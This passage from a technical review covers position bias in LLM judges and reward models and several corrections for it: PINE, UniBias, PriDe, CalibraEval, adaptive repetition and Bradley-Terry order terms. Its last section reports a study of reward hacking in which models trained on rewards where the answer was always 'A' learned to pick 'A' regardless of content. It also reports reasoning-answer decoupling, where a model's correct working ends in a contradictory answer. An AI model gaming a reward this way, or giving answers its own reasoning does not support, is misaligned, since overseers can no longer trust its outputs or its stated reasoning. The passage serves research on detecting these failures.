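| Qwen-1.5-7B | 62.1 | 54.3 | 58.2 | 59.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen-1.5-32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
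| Qwen-1.5-72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen-1.5-110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 8 to 10 percentage points over random order in most cases, but the gain falls in that range for only four of the nine judges. Across all nine, it ranges from 0.8 to 11.7 points and averages 7.1.

The random-order baseline looks wrong. It uses each order about half the time, so it should score close to the average of the two fixed orders, but for four judges it scored below both. Something else may have differed between the runs. PINE's mean gain over the average of the two orders is only 3.6 points. Llama-3-8B gains almost nothing, about the same as if it had kept every consistent verdict and chosen at random on pairs where the verdict changed with the order. Llama-3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B still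 gain clearly, while Qwen-1.5-72B loses about seven points. Over all four categories, the gain on this measure is below two points for every judge except Qwen-1.5-4B.

With PINE, Llama-3-70B rose from 22nd to 7th among generative models on the September 2024 reasoning leaderboard. It scored 87.6%, slightly higher than two 2024 OpenAI models, GPT-4-0125-preview (86.9%) and GPT-4o-2024-08-06 (86.6%). Neither OpenAI model used such a correction, and all three models are now far behind the best available.

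PINE also caused some errors, mostly on the hard chat and safety pairs. Judges sometimes answered the user's question instead of comparing the two responses, or gave a verdict in a format the scoring program could not read.

### What PINE costs

Judging with PINE took about twice as long as normal, or roughly as long as judging both orders separately. Answering questions from 20 retrieved documents took about eight times as long as normal, although the code was not optimised. PINE also requires the model's weights and control over its attention, so customers who can access a model only through a company's interface cannot use it.

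Another drawback of PINE is that it gives the model inputs unlike those in its training. A token normally has one position throughout the network, but with PINE an answer may be near in one head and far in the next. *RoToR* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) attributes some of PINE's weaker results to this mismatch. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.3% normally and 64.8% with PINE. Part of that loss may come from options like "None of the above", which make sense only in a particular place, but the model also scored lower on average with PINE when the options were in other orders (63.6%, against 65.5% without it).

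Yoon and colleagues also found that, at the low numerical precision common in practice, 42% of the segments in prompts with 30 documents had similarity scores that tied with others. Ties can make the result depend on input order again, which breaks the guarantee. Comparing only two answers gives fewer chances for ties, but the experiments did not include pairwise judging.

The RoToR method avoids similarity scores by using one fixed order throughout the network, such as alphabetical order. It is faster, and ties occur only when two segments are identical. In a judge, alphabetical order would make verdicts perfectly consistent, but any remaining position preference would favor an answer based on its opening words.

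### What the architecture leaves open

PINE's proof shows that a judge has no position bias if neither causal attention nor position encoding carries information about the order of the answers. It doesn't show that these two parts determine which position a judge favours, or how strongly.

A comparison by Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggests that architecture alone doesn't explain which position a model prefers. They blocked attention between the two answers but kept the position encoding. Llama-3-8B normally scored 14 points higher on reasoning pairs when the better answer came first. With the attention blocked, it scored 23 points higher when the better answer came second. That fits their theory, because removing the pull towards early text should leave the pull towards nearby text. But in Qwen-1.5-7B, the same change increased the lean towards the first answer from 8 points to 17. Since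 the effect was opposite in the two models, the learned weights must matter too.

The preferred position also differed between a smaller and a larger Qwen model. On the whole benchmark, Qwen-1.5-4B scored 29.5% with the better answer first and 76.6% with it second, while Qwen-1.5-110B scored 87.2% and 75.7%. Larger models usually have more layers, and Wu and colleagues predict that adding layers strengthens the pull towards early text. But larger models are also more capable, so we can't tell from this comparison whether depth or capability explains the difference. Architecture alone also can't explain why GPT-4 favoured opposite positions on Shi and colleagues' two benchmarks.

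Training data is another possible cause of the preference. Wu and colleagues tested this on very small networks that were given eight labelled items and had to return the label of the one that matched a query. When the matching item was equally likely to be in any position, deeper networks still favoured early items. When it was always first or last, two-layer networks with position encoding learned to favour both ends. Networks with causal attention but no position encoding learned to favour only the first position. In this toy setting, the architecture limited which biases a network could learn, and the training data strongly influenced which of those it did learn.

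The evidence is weaker for full-size models. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026), which concerns models that sort search results, proposes but does not test the same two sources: the architecture, and fine-tuning data in which relevant passages are spread unevenly across the list. A judge could plausibly acquire a similar bias from training pairs in which the better answer usually comes first. One could test this by fine-tuning copies of a single model on the same pairs and varying only how often the better answer comes first.

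### Removing the preference from inside

If learned weights carry much of the bias, researchers may be able to find and disable the parts responsible. In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) tried this on Llama-2 7B and other models. In Llama-2 they found an attention head that favoured the first option of a multiple-choice question, regardless of which option was correct or how the options were ordered. The model also favoured the label "A", and they traced this kind of preference to the feed-forward layers, which process tokens one at a time. Position bias and label bias can therefore arise in different parts of the same network.

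UniBias reads off how much each head adds to the score of each option name. It counts a head as biased if three things hold:

- its output has a lot to do with the option names;
- it favours some names over others;
- its contribution hardly changes between examples with different correct answers.

The third condition distinguishes a fixed bias from a response to content. Zhou and colleagues set the thresholds on 20 labelled examples per class, choosing the combination that gave the most balanced average scores. They then masked the biased heads and the biased parts of the feed-forward layers by setting their outputs to zero, which does not increase the running time.

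Masking generally raised accuracy in their tests on classification and multiple-choice questions, but they did not test pairwise judging. Judges whose preferred position changes from pair to pair might be harder to fix by masking, because a head with that pattern would probably fail the third condition and so would not be masked.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, intervened on representations instead of attention heads. They studied five reward models that score one response at a time, so position here means the order of the answer options in the user's prompt. They varied the position of the correct option and measured how often each model gave the correct response the highest score. Four models favoured the first option over the last, and the fifth, an older model based on DeBERTa, strongly favoured the last. This was the largest bias in the study, and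 it arose without causal attention, since DeBERTa's attention runs in both directions.

The correction starts from the final layer's representation of the last token. Fein and colleagues averaged it over examples in which the chosen answer stood in a given place, subtracted the average for other places, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction p that stands for the place. They then replaced each representation h with

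h − (p · h)p

which removes the part of h that lies along p, and computed the reward from what was left. The table gives the results on grade-school maths, where the bias was generally largest. For multiple choice, it shows the standard deviation of accuracy across places A to D. For options listed in a sentence, it shows the gap in accuracy between first and last place. All figures are in percentage points.

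| Reward model | Multiple choice, before | After | Options in a sentence, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 27.7 | 4.3 | 37.2 | 8.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 | 16.0 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 | 7.9 | 18.2 | 16.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 | 7.7 | 24.3 | 19.1 |

The intervention removed most of DeBERTa's bias here but much less of the bias in the newer models, except for Skywork-Qwen-8B when the options were in a sentence. It did little harm to accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, which changed by at most 0.7 points for the four newer models and fell from 26.4% to 24.3% for DeBERTa.

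The last two models in the table, from AllenAI and Skywork, both build on Llama-3.1-8B but differ in their fine-tuning. On MMLU, the spread across positions was 5.3 points for AllenAI's model and 0.8 for Skywork's. Fine-tuning is therefore the most likely reason for the gap.

It is unclear whether the same correction would work for a judge that writes a critique. These reward models compute their score directly from the representation that the correction changes. In a written critique, the order of the answers can influence every sentence before the verdict, so by the last token the critique may already support the answer in the position the judge favours.

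## Correcting verdicts after the judge has been trained

Masking attention heads or reassigning positions requires access to the model's weights. A post-hoc correction usually needs only the judge's outputs, because it changes either the prompts the judge receives or the way an evaluator combines the verdicts. Most of these corrections rely on the fact that swapping two answers reverses the effect of the position term b and leaves the content preference q unchanged.

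### Combining the two orders of a pair

The simplest procedure is to judge the pair in both orders, keep the verdict if it is the same both times, and otherwise call the pair a tie or drop it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *CalibraEval* that this makes verdicts more reliable but may lose information about which answer is better.

Suppose a judge has q = 1 and b = 2 on some pair. It is right with probability s(3) = 0.953 when the better answer comes first and s(−1) = 0.269 when it comes second. If the judge always gives its more probable verdict, it picks the first answer in both orders, and the pair becomes a tie. A judge with the same b but no preference between the answers (q = 0) would give the same two verdicts, so we can't tell from the verdicts that this judge prefers the better answer.

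The probabilities can show it:

| How the evaluator combines the two orders | Result for the better answer |
| --- | --- |
| Two hard verdicts | Tie |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.611 |
| Average of the log-odds | 1, a probability of 0.731 |

The log-odds in favour of the better answer are q + b = 3 in one order and q − b = −1 in the other. Their average is 1, which equals q. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives a figure closer to one half than the probability corresponding to q. *DIAL* includes a proof that, under this model, the two averages always favour the same answer, so either can be used to pick the winner. The difference matters when someone uses the number itself, for instance as a training reward.

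Hard verdicts carry more information if the judge samples them. In the example, the judge is right in both orders with probability 0.953 × 0.269 = 0.256 and wrong in both with probability 0.047 × 0.731 = 0.035, so verdicts that agree are right 88% of the time. The ratio of 0.256 to 0.035 is exp(2q), which doesn't depend on b. A stronger lean therefore makes agreement rarer but doesn't make the verdicts that agree less accurate. The two verdicts agree 29% of the time here, compared with 61% if b were zero. The invented judge that was consistent on 41 of 100 pairs was right on 38 of those 41, or 93%, although its ordinary accuracy was 67.5%.

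Verdict probabilities are harder to get from a judge that writes a critique before its verdict. The critique usually settles the verdict, so the probability of either verdict letter is close to 0 or 1 and reflects only that critique. To estimate the judge's overall probability, the evaluator has to sample many critiques with the responses in each order.

### Subtracting one estimate from every pair

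Judging both orders doubles the number of calls. If the lean is about the same on every pair, an evaluator can measure it on a few pairs and subtract it from the rest. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, do this with a method called PriDe. They designed and tested it on multiple-choice exam questions, not on pairwise judges, but with two options it works like this:

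1. Run a small share of the items, say 5%, in both orders.
2. For each of these items, average the log-probability of "A" over the two orders, do the same for "B", and rescale the results to probabilities that sum to one. Each answer has carried each name once, so quality cancels. What remains is the prior, the model's preference between the option names before content counts.
3. Average the priors over the sample.
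4. Run every other item in one order only, divide each option's probability by its prior, and rescale.

For the judge with q = 1 and b = 2, the log-odds of "A" are 3 when "A" is the better answer and 1 when it is the worse one. Their average is b, and subtracting it leaves log-odds of 1 and −1, so the corrected verdict is the better answer in both orders.

PriDe's prior mixes label bias with position bias, because "A" always comes first. For many of the 20 models in the study, the label mattered more than the position. To measure how uneven a model's accuracy was, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues grouped the questions by correct option and took the standard deviation of accuracy across the groups. On the MMLU exam, GPT-3.5-turbo's standard deviation was 5.5 points with the usual letters and 1.0 without them. They don't recommend removing the letters as a fix, because doing so usually lowered accuracy.

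PriDe's estimate of the prior was stable whether it used 2% or 20% of the items. The prior also carried over reasonably well between subjects, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different. Most of the answers PriDe changed were ones in which the model had low confidence, as one would expect if a moderate bias decides only the close cases.

CalibraEval replaces the subtraction with a curve that it learns from the data. It runs each pair in a sample three times and records the probability of "A":

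- p₀, in the original arrangement;
- p₁, after the answers change places and keep their names;
- p₂, after the answers change places under fixed names, so that "A" now refers to the other answer.

For an unbiased judge, p₀ equals p₁, and p₀ and p₂ sum to one. CalibraEval looks for a function g that brings the judge as close to this as possible, by minimising the following sum over the sample:

[g(p₀) + g(p₂) − 1]² + [g(p₀) − g(p₁)]² − λ[g(p₀) − g(p₂)]²

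The last term, weighted by λ = 0.5, rewards keeping the two answers apart. Without it, the method could satisfy the rest of the objective by setting g to one half everywhere. The function must also preserve order, so if one probability of "A" is higher than another before the correction, it can't be lower afterward. None of this requires knowing which answer is better. PriDe's subtraction is one of the functions that CalibraEval could in principle find.

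Li and colleagues tested both methods on six judges and three sets of answer pairs. They measured agreement across the arrangements with Fleiss's kappa, on which 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. These are the averages over the three sets:

| Judge | Uncorrected | PriDe | CalibraEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.1 | 37.4 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.6 | 23.7 | 27.6 |
| Qwen-14B | 28.7 | 30.2 | 35.7 |
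| Qwen-72B | 77.5 | 77.9 | 80.0 |
| ChatGPT | 40.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 77.5 | 78.5 |

CalibraEval beats PriDe for every judge, but the gains are modest and nearly vanish for GPT-4o. The effect on accuracy is also small, with ChatGPT rising from 65.3% to 67.1% on RewardBench.

A judge whose only fault was a constant preference for "A" would have scored 100 after the correction. These judges scored far lower, so most of their inconsistency must have another source, possibly a preference for whichever answer comes first. When the answers swap places but keep their labels, that preference helps "A" in one order and hurts it in the other, and a correction based only on the probability of "A" can't undo both effects.

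The comparison also leaves out plain averaging. In the main experiment, Li and colleagues fitted the curve on the whole test set, so they had already run every pair in three of the four arrangements of labels and positions. Running the fourth and averaging all four would have guaranteed perfectly consistent verdicts. CalibraEval makes more sense when the curve is fitted on a small sample, since a tenth of the data gave most of the improvement for ChatGPT.

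### When one correction can serve every pair

Whether a single correction is enough depends on how b varies between pairs, and on whether there is any q to recover.

If the position bias b is the same for every pair, subtracting it from each result leaves the judge's content preference. The evaluator can estimate b from a small sample of pairs judged in both orders, then run the remaining pairs in only one order.

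If b varies, subtracting its average leaves a remainder on each pair, and the more probable verdict still flips wherever that remainder is larger than q. Suppose b is 2 on half the pairs and −2 on the other half. The average is zero, so the correction changes nothing, and every pair with q below 2 still flips. A cleverer curve doesn't help. Consider three pairs on which the judge gives the first answer log-odds of 3:

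| Preference for the answer shown first | Position term | Log-odds for it when first | Log-odds for it when second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| −1 | 4 | 3 | −5 |

In the last row, the judge actually prefers the other answer. Any function of the first verdict's probability gives the same result for all three pairs, whereas averaging the log-odds over both orders gives 3, 1 and −1. Correcting for a position term that varies between pairs therefore requires verdicts on each pair in both orders.

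If the judge has no preference between two answers apart from their position (q = 0), its log-odds in the two orders are b and −b, which average to zero however large the position bias b is. This tie is correct if the answers are equally good. If one is better, no correction can recover that from the judge's verdicts, and the evaluator needs a judge that can detect the difference.

Real judges often favour the first answer on some pairs and the last answer on others. In *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) asked three unnamed models to compare each pair 12 times in each order. On Emerton-DPO, a set of preference pairs, one model was consistent on 37% of pairs, leaned towards the first answer on 30% and leaned towards the last on 33%. Because the two leanings nearly cancelled out, a global correction would have had almost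 no net bias to subtract. Another model leaned towards the first answer on 63% of the same pairs and towards the last on 13%, so a global correction could have helped somewhat.

An estimate of position bias from one task may not transfer to another. Xu, Zeng and colleagues fitted a position term of +0.05 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on short factual answers, while the *BayesJudge* estimate for the same model on news summaries is about −4.7. Using either estimate to correct verdicts on the other task would have worked badly. The two studies' estimates are much closer for GPT-4o-mini (−0.84 and −1.1) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (−0.08 and −0.2).

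### Asking again until the tie breaks

Vardasbi and colleagues deal with the variation by treating each pair separately. Their method repeats the comparison only when the two orders disagree:

1. Ask the judge for a verdict in both orders.
2. If one answer has more votes in total, stop and return it.
3. If the votes are level, ask in both orders again and add the new votes.
4. After 12 rounds, or 24 calls, call it a tie.

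The method relies on the finding that, for nearly every pair, the judge gave the same verdict all 12 times in at least one of the two orders. The exceptions were 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. The proposed explanation is that a judge is consistent when its position bias and its content preference favour the same answer, and may vary its verdict when they conflict. The first time its verdict changes, the vote shifts towards the answer it picks consistently in the other order, and further rounds are unlikely to reverse that shift.

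Vardasbi and colleagues report that their method matches the accuracy of a full 24-call vote with an average of 3.1 to 9.4 calls per pair. Judging each pair only once in each order was clearly less accurate. A second version also collects a confidence rating from the judge and stops sooner on pairs that seem likely to stay tied. It needed 2.4 to 4.7 calls per pair and was slightly less accurate.

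That equivalence requires the judge to be steady in one order. The judge with q = 1 and b = 2 isn't quite steady in either, because it errs 5% of the time even when the better answer comes first. If its verdicts are independent draws, early stopping takes about seven calls on average and returns the wrong answer on about 12% of such pairs. A full vote of 24 calls would be wrong on 2.5% and tied on 7%.

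Early stopping is also risky where the judge has no preference. With q = 0 and b = 2, the two verdicts agree by chance in 21% of rounds. Over 12 rounds, the procedure would declare a winner on 94% of these pairs, and each winner would be random. Judging each order once and accepting the tie would produce a random winner on only 21%. (Lowering the sampling temperature makes chance agreement rarer, but it also makes a judge with a real, weak preference less likely ever to break its tie.)

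### Asking a second model to check the verdict

Yang, Bao and colleagues, in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (NeurIPS 2025), add a second model, which they call the Reasoning-based Bias Detector:

1. The judge compares the answers in one order.
2. The detector receives the question, the answers, the verdict, the judge's name and definitions of four biases. It writes an analysis and labels the verdict as biased or not.
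3. If the label is "no", the verdict stands.
4. If the label is "yes", the judge sees the analysis and decides again. The detector then checks the new verdict, up to a set number of rounds.

To make training data for position bias, Yang and colleagues ran judges on human-labelled pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbot answers. They counted a verdict as biased if the judge was right in the original order and wrong when the two answers were swapped. A larger reasoning model then wrote an explanation for each case, and they kept the explanations that reached the correct label. They fine-tuned detectors of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on about 1,670 examples covering position bias and three other biases.

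With the 8-billion-parameter detector, consistent accuracy on the position test (which the paper calls "consistency") rose for all eight judges, from an average of 53.0% to 60.2%. Ordinary accuracy rose only slightly, from 65.6% to 66.3%.

Together, those two results are less encouraging than the first alone. If the accuracy figures are typical of both orders, the identity between accuracy and flips implies that the flip rate fell from about 25% to 12%. But the share of pairs on which the judges were wrong in both orders rose from about 22% to 28%. Of every 13 flips the detector removed, about seven became right verdicts and six became wrong ones, which is only slightly better than settling each flip by a coin toss.

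One likely reason is that the detector is given the answers in only one order. It can't test whether swapping them would change the verdict, so it has to infer this from their content, which amounts to judging the answers itself. It did far better on length bias, where the cause is visible in the text. Average accuracy rose by 37 points on a length-bias test in which the correct answers were very short.

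The detector works with any judge that accepts text, including closed models. It added 1.5 seconds and about a quarter of a US cent to each comparison when GPT-4o was the judge. But some judges kept verdicts that the detector had flagged, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were among those that did so most often.

### Fitting an order term for each judge

When the aim is to rank a set of models, the evaluator can estimate the position term together with the ranking. *DIAL*, from September 2026, does this by extending the Bradley-Terry model. Let θ(k, i) be the score that judge k's verdicts imply for model i. Then

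log-odds that judge k prefers i to j = θ(k, i) − θ(k, j) + a·b(k)

where a is 1 if i's answer comes first and −1 if it comes second. The difference in scores plays the part of q, and each judge has its own position term. Maximum likelihood gives all the scores and position terms at once, and the corrected ranking uses the scores alone.

Estimating the position bias b works only if the comparisons contain enough information to separate it from quality. Suppose a leaderboard always shows the newcomer's answer first and an established model's second. If the newcomers win often, they may be better, or the judge may favour the answer shown first. Adding a constant to every newcomer's score changes the predicted verdicts in exactly the same way as raising b, so collecting more data this way cannot distinguish the two explanations.

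Showing some pairs in both orders solves the problem, provided that a chain of comparisons connects all the models. *DIAL* gives a weaker condition that is also sufficient. To get the total for a closed loop of comparisons, we go round it and count +1 for each step from the first-shown model to the second and −1 for each step the other way. If at least one loop has a nonzero total, the data determine b. For example, if X is shown before Y, Y before Z and Z before X, the score differences cancel round the loop and the log-odds add up to 3b. Any three models that have all been compared with one another are enough, because three numbers that are each 1 or −1 can't sum to zero.

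*DIAL* proves that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model is generally misspecified when it is fitted to the average of the two orders, meaning that no set of scores reproduces the averaged probabilities. For example, if three models have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the judge has position bias b = 2, the averaged probabilities correspond to log-odds of 0.45 between neighbours and 1.05 between the top and bottom models. In a Bradley-Terry model, the gap between top and bottom has to be the sum of the two smaller gaps, which is 0.90. The mismatch may not matter much in practice, because averaging never changes which model in a pair is ahead, and over a modest range of scores it acts roughly like shrinking them all by the same factor.

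The study's dataset contains 410,164 judgments by 21 judges, 18 open-weight and three commercial. The judges compared answers from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM in both orders. The study dropped a 22nd judge, which called a tie more than half the time. The fits exclude ties, which make up 7% of the judgments. Fitted position terms varied widely in size and direction between judges.

The study tested the correction using the five most order-sensitive judges and only 5% of the swapped comparisons. A model that pooled all the verdicts and ignored order became clearly worse at predicting held-out human choices, while *DIAL* stayed stable. *DIAL* also stayed stable when the study added eight artificial judges that chose the first answer 90% of the time, regardless of content. This test is harsh on the alternatives, because running every pair in both orders avoids most of the problem.

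The model assumes that b is constant for each judge, but for real judges it varies. In the study's simulation, when b varied between pairs with a standard deviation of up to 1, the rank correlation with the true ranking fell from about 0.98 to 0.93. So a constant term can be good enough for a ranking even when it would leave many individual verdicts uncorrected.

In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) fit a similar model to GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, adding terms for answer length and for favouring models from the judge's own company. They estimate a position term of −0.165, a slight lean towards the second answer. They treat the effect as confirmed, although the printed 95% interval, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero. An interval centred on the estimate would end near −0.077, so the plus sign is probably a misprint.

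The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a correlation of 0.80, which means they disagreed on about one pair of models in ten. The correction for position can't account for all of that disagreement, because the other terms were larger or about as large. But order still matters in this ranking because Claude-v1's answers appeared second far more often than first, while Llama-13B's did the opposite.

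### Agreement with people

Removing order effects leaves the judge's own preference, which people may not share. *DIAL* addresses this problem in a separate step. It looks for a ranking that the corrected judges have in common, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to decide how far to trust that ranking.

Estimating the scores of N models from n human comparisons alone gives an expected error of about (N − 1)/2n. Taking the judges' common ranking as given and estimating only its scale from the human data gives an expected error of about 1/2n, plus a fixed error for any real disagreement between judges and people. With 20 models and 300 human comparisons, that is 0.032 against 0.002 plus the disagreement. The judges therefore help a great deal when human labels are scarce, but the fixed error dominates as labels accumulate. *DIAL* chooses the weight on the judges by estimating how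 well each setting would predict a human comparison left out of the fit.

On Chatbot Arena, this produced good agreement with held-out human rankings, even with so few labels that a model fitted to human labels alone often had no finite solution. That model needed 800 labels to be fitted reliably.

For prompts in languages other than English, the study's statistical test rejected the judges' overall ranking as a match for human preferences in every usable split of the data. The test never rejected the common ranking derived from those prompts alone. Order effects had already been removed from all of these judges, so position bias can't explain the mismatch.

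A preference for longer answers also remains after a correction for order. In one comparison by Xu, Zeng and colleagues, voting over both orders found 61% of the best answers, the same as simple win-counting, because the judges still favoured elaborate answers. Correcting for elaborateness as well raised this to 85%. That correction assumes that elaborate answers are no better than plain ones, and it can make the results worse. On SummEval, where people gave longer summaries higher scores, correcting for length lowered the figure from 52% to 43%.

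### What the corrections cost, and where they are enough

The cost of each method depends on how many judge calls it makes and on what access it needs:

| Correction | Judge calls per pair | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swap and call a flip a tie | 2 | Verdicts |
| Average the two orders | 2 | Probabilities, or many samples |
| PriDe, prior from 5% of pairs | 1.05 | Probabilities, or many samples |
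| CalibraEval, curve from 10% of pairs | 1.2 | Probabilities |
| Early stopping | 2.4 to 9.4 on average | Verdicts, with some randomness |
| Bias detector | 1, plus 1 more after each flag | Verdicts and a second model |
| Order term for each judge | 1, if the orders vary suitably | Many comparisons among the same models |

Estimating a judge's probabilities by sampling can be expensive. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues couldn't see GPT-3.5-turbo's probabilities, so they drew 100 answers per prompt to estimate them. Another correction is to call a pair a tie if the verdict flips when the answers are swapped, but this mostly discards close pairs, which are often the ones on which the evaluator most wanted a verdict.

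Post-hoc correction still has advantages. Several of these methods work on closed models, which an outside evaluator can't retrain. The raw verdicts remain on record, so anyone can compare the results with and without the correction. Katoch and colleagues also point out that fitting such a statistical model takes negligible computing power next to generating and judging the answers.

Ranking may need even less correction. Xu, Zeng and colleagues gave 15 judges sets of 30 answers, built from true and false statements so that exactly five answers in each set were fully correct. The judges compared every pair of answers in both orders. GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 all had position terms between 0.95 and 1.42, strong enough to overturn many close verdicts. Yet counting wins identified all five correct answers in every set these four judges saw. The sample was small,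 with three sets for each of the first three judges and one for Opus, and the correct answers were clearly better than the rest.

Counting wins worked there because each answer took part in 58 comparisons, appearing first in half of them and second in the other half. When a prompt has only two answers, there are no comparisons with other answers to count. The evaluator has to run the comparison in both orders, and may still end up with a tie if the verdicts conflict and the judge's probabilities are unavailable.

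## Models that learned to pick option A from correct rewards

Reinforcement learning can create a position bias even when every reward is correct. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) showed this in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, using models that solve maths problems rather than compare answers.

The experiment used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. GPT-4.1-mini turned each problem into a four-option question by writing three wrong answers modelled on common mistakes. Mishra and colleagues then made two versions of the 1,266 training questions that differed only in the position of the correct answer, which was random in the control version and always A in the biased version.

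Ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, were trained on each version with GRPO. Over three training stages, the models first gave only a letter, then a letter followed by reasoning, and finally reasoning followed by a letter. The reward depended on the format and on whether the letter was correct, not on the reasoning. The final test had 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions.

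### Why the reward cannot tell solving from picking A

A model can earn full reward on the biased version by solving every problem or by always answering "A", because both strategies give the same answer to every training question. Such a reward is confounded, meaning that it is correct on every training example but a feature unrelated to the task predicts it perfectly.

The two-number model shows the problem. Let q be the pull towards the correct option and b an extra pull towards option A, both measured against an ordinary wrong option. If the correct answer is always A, the model is right with probability

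exp(q + b) / (exp(q + b) + 3)

The reward therefore depends only on the sum of q and b. A model with q = 4 and b = 0, which can do the maths, and a model with q = 0 and b = 4, which can't and just favours A, are both right 95% of the time. On shuffled questions the first still scores 95%, while the second scores 25%. More training data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them, just as more comparisons can't separate quality from order on a leaderboard that always shows newcomers first.

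What a model learns then depends on which strategy is easier to acquire. Favouring A takes one rule for all questions, whereas solving them takes better arithmetic. GRPO doesn't favour the harder route. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, write the chance of a right answer as

p_r + (1 − p_r) × p_g

where p_r is the chance of reaching it by reasoning and p_g the chance of hitting it some other way. Within a group, every right output gets the same advantage, however the model arrived at it. With four shuffled options, a random guess has a p_g of one quarter. In the biased version, a model that falls back on "A" has a p_g of one.

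Research on game-playing agents had already found such failures. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning and stressed that the feedback in such cases is correct. The agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

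### How far the models fell for it

After training on shuffled options, Llama 3.1 8B got 82% of the test questions right and chose A on 26%. After training on the biased version, it got 31% right and chose A on 94%. Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 67% right and chose A on 33% after shuffled training, compared with 26% right and 99% A after biased training.

The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept high accuracy and chose A at close to normal rates. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Llama 3.1 8B collapsed into choosing A and the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-7B largely did not. One possible reason is that when a model solves a problem in every sample, all the samples get the same reward, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Mishra and colleagues did not test this. It also wouldn't fully prevent the bias in the letter-only stage, where even a capable model can't write out its working.

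Mishra and colleagues tracked the models' answers to shuffled validation questions during training. In the susceptible models, the share of A answers rose quickly during training on the biased version, so the habit did not come only from the base models. The timing varied between models and between runs of the same model. Once a model always answers "A", its outputs differ in reward only because of format, so further biased training does nothing to undo the habit.

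Accuracy alone can't show whether such a model has lost its maths ability or still has it but picks A anyway. If Llama 3.1 8B picked A regardless of content on 92% of the questions and answered the rest as well as before, it would choose A 94% of the time and get about 30% right. If it had lost all its maths ability, it would get 25% right. The standard error on 135 questions is about four percentage points, so one run could hardly distinguish the two cases.

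### Correct working followed by "A"

The written reasoning gives a better indication. One test question involved three juice boxes. The cheapest cost $4, and the other two cost $5 and $7 more than that. The task was to find the price difference between those two. After biased training, Qwen2.5-3B worked out prices of $9 and $11 and a difference of $2, which was option D. It then answered "A", which was $3, although nothing in its working supported that answer.

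Mishra and colleagues call this reasoning-answer decoupling and measured it in two ways. A numeric check counts a case when the last number in the reasoning is correct but the chosen option is wrong. The other method has GPT-4.1-mini compare the reasoning with a verified solution. These are the rates as a percentage of all test questions:

| Model | Numeric check, shuffled training | Numeric check, biased training | GPT-4.1-mini, shuffled training | GPT-4.1-mini, biased training |
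| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.5 | 4.9 | 21.7 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2 | 28.6 | 11.4 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 | 19.3 | 5.7 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.0 | 2.7 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 | 6.2 | 9.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.7 | 9.9 | 31.1 | 26.9 |
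| Gemma 3 4B | 1.2 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 8.9 |

A low override rate can have different causes. Qwen2.5-14B rarely overrode its working because it had mostly resisted the shortcut, while the smallest models probably had little correct working to override.

The two methods disagree most about Qwen2.5-3B. A model that always answers "A" is wrong on about three-quarters of a shuffled test, so a rate of 66% would mean that it could still do the maths almost as well as before. The numeric check supports a much weaker claim, but it probably undercounts because it misses correct working that ends on some other number. GPT-4.1-mini seems to overcount, at least for weak models, since its rate for Gemma 3 1B is 31% even after shuffled training. The reported spread between runs for Qwen2.5-3B also contains a misprint or an error. For one condition it is 0.000 ± 0.020, which is impossible for a rate that can't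 be negative. The rise is too large to doubt, but the 66% figure is unreliable.

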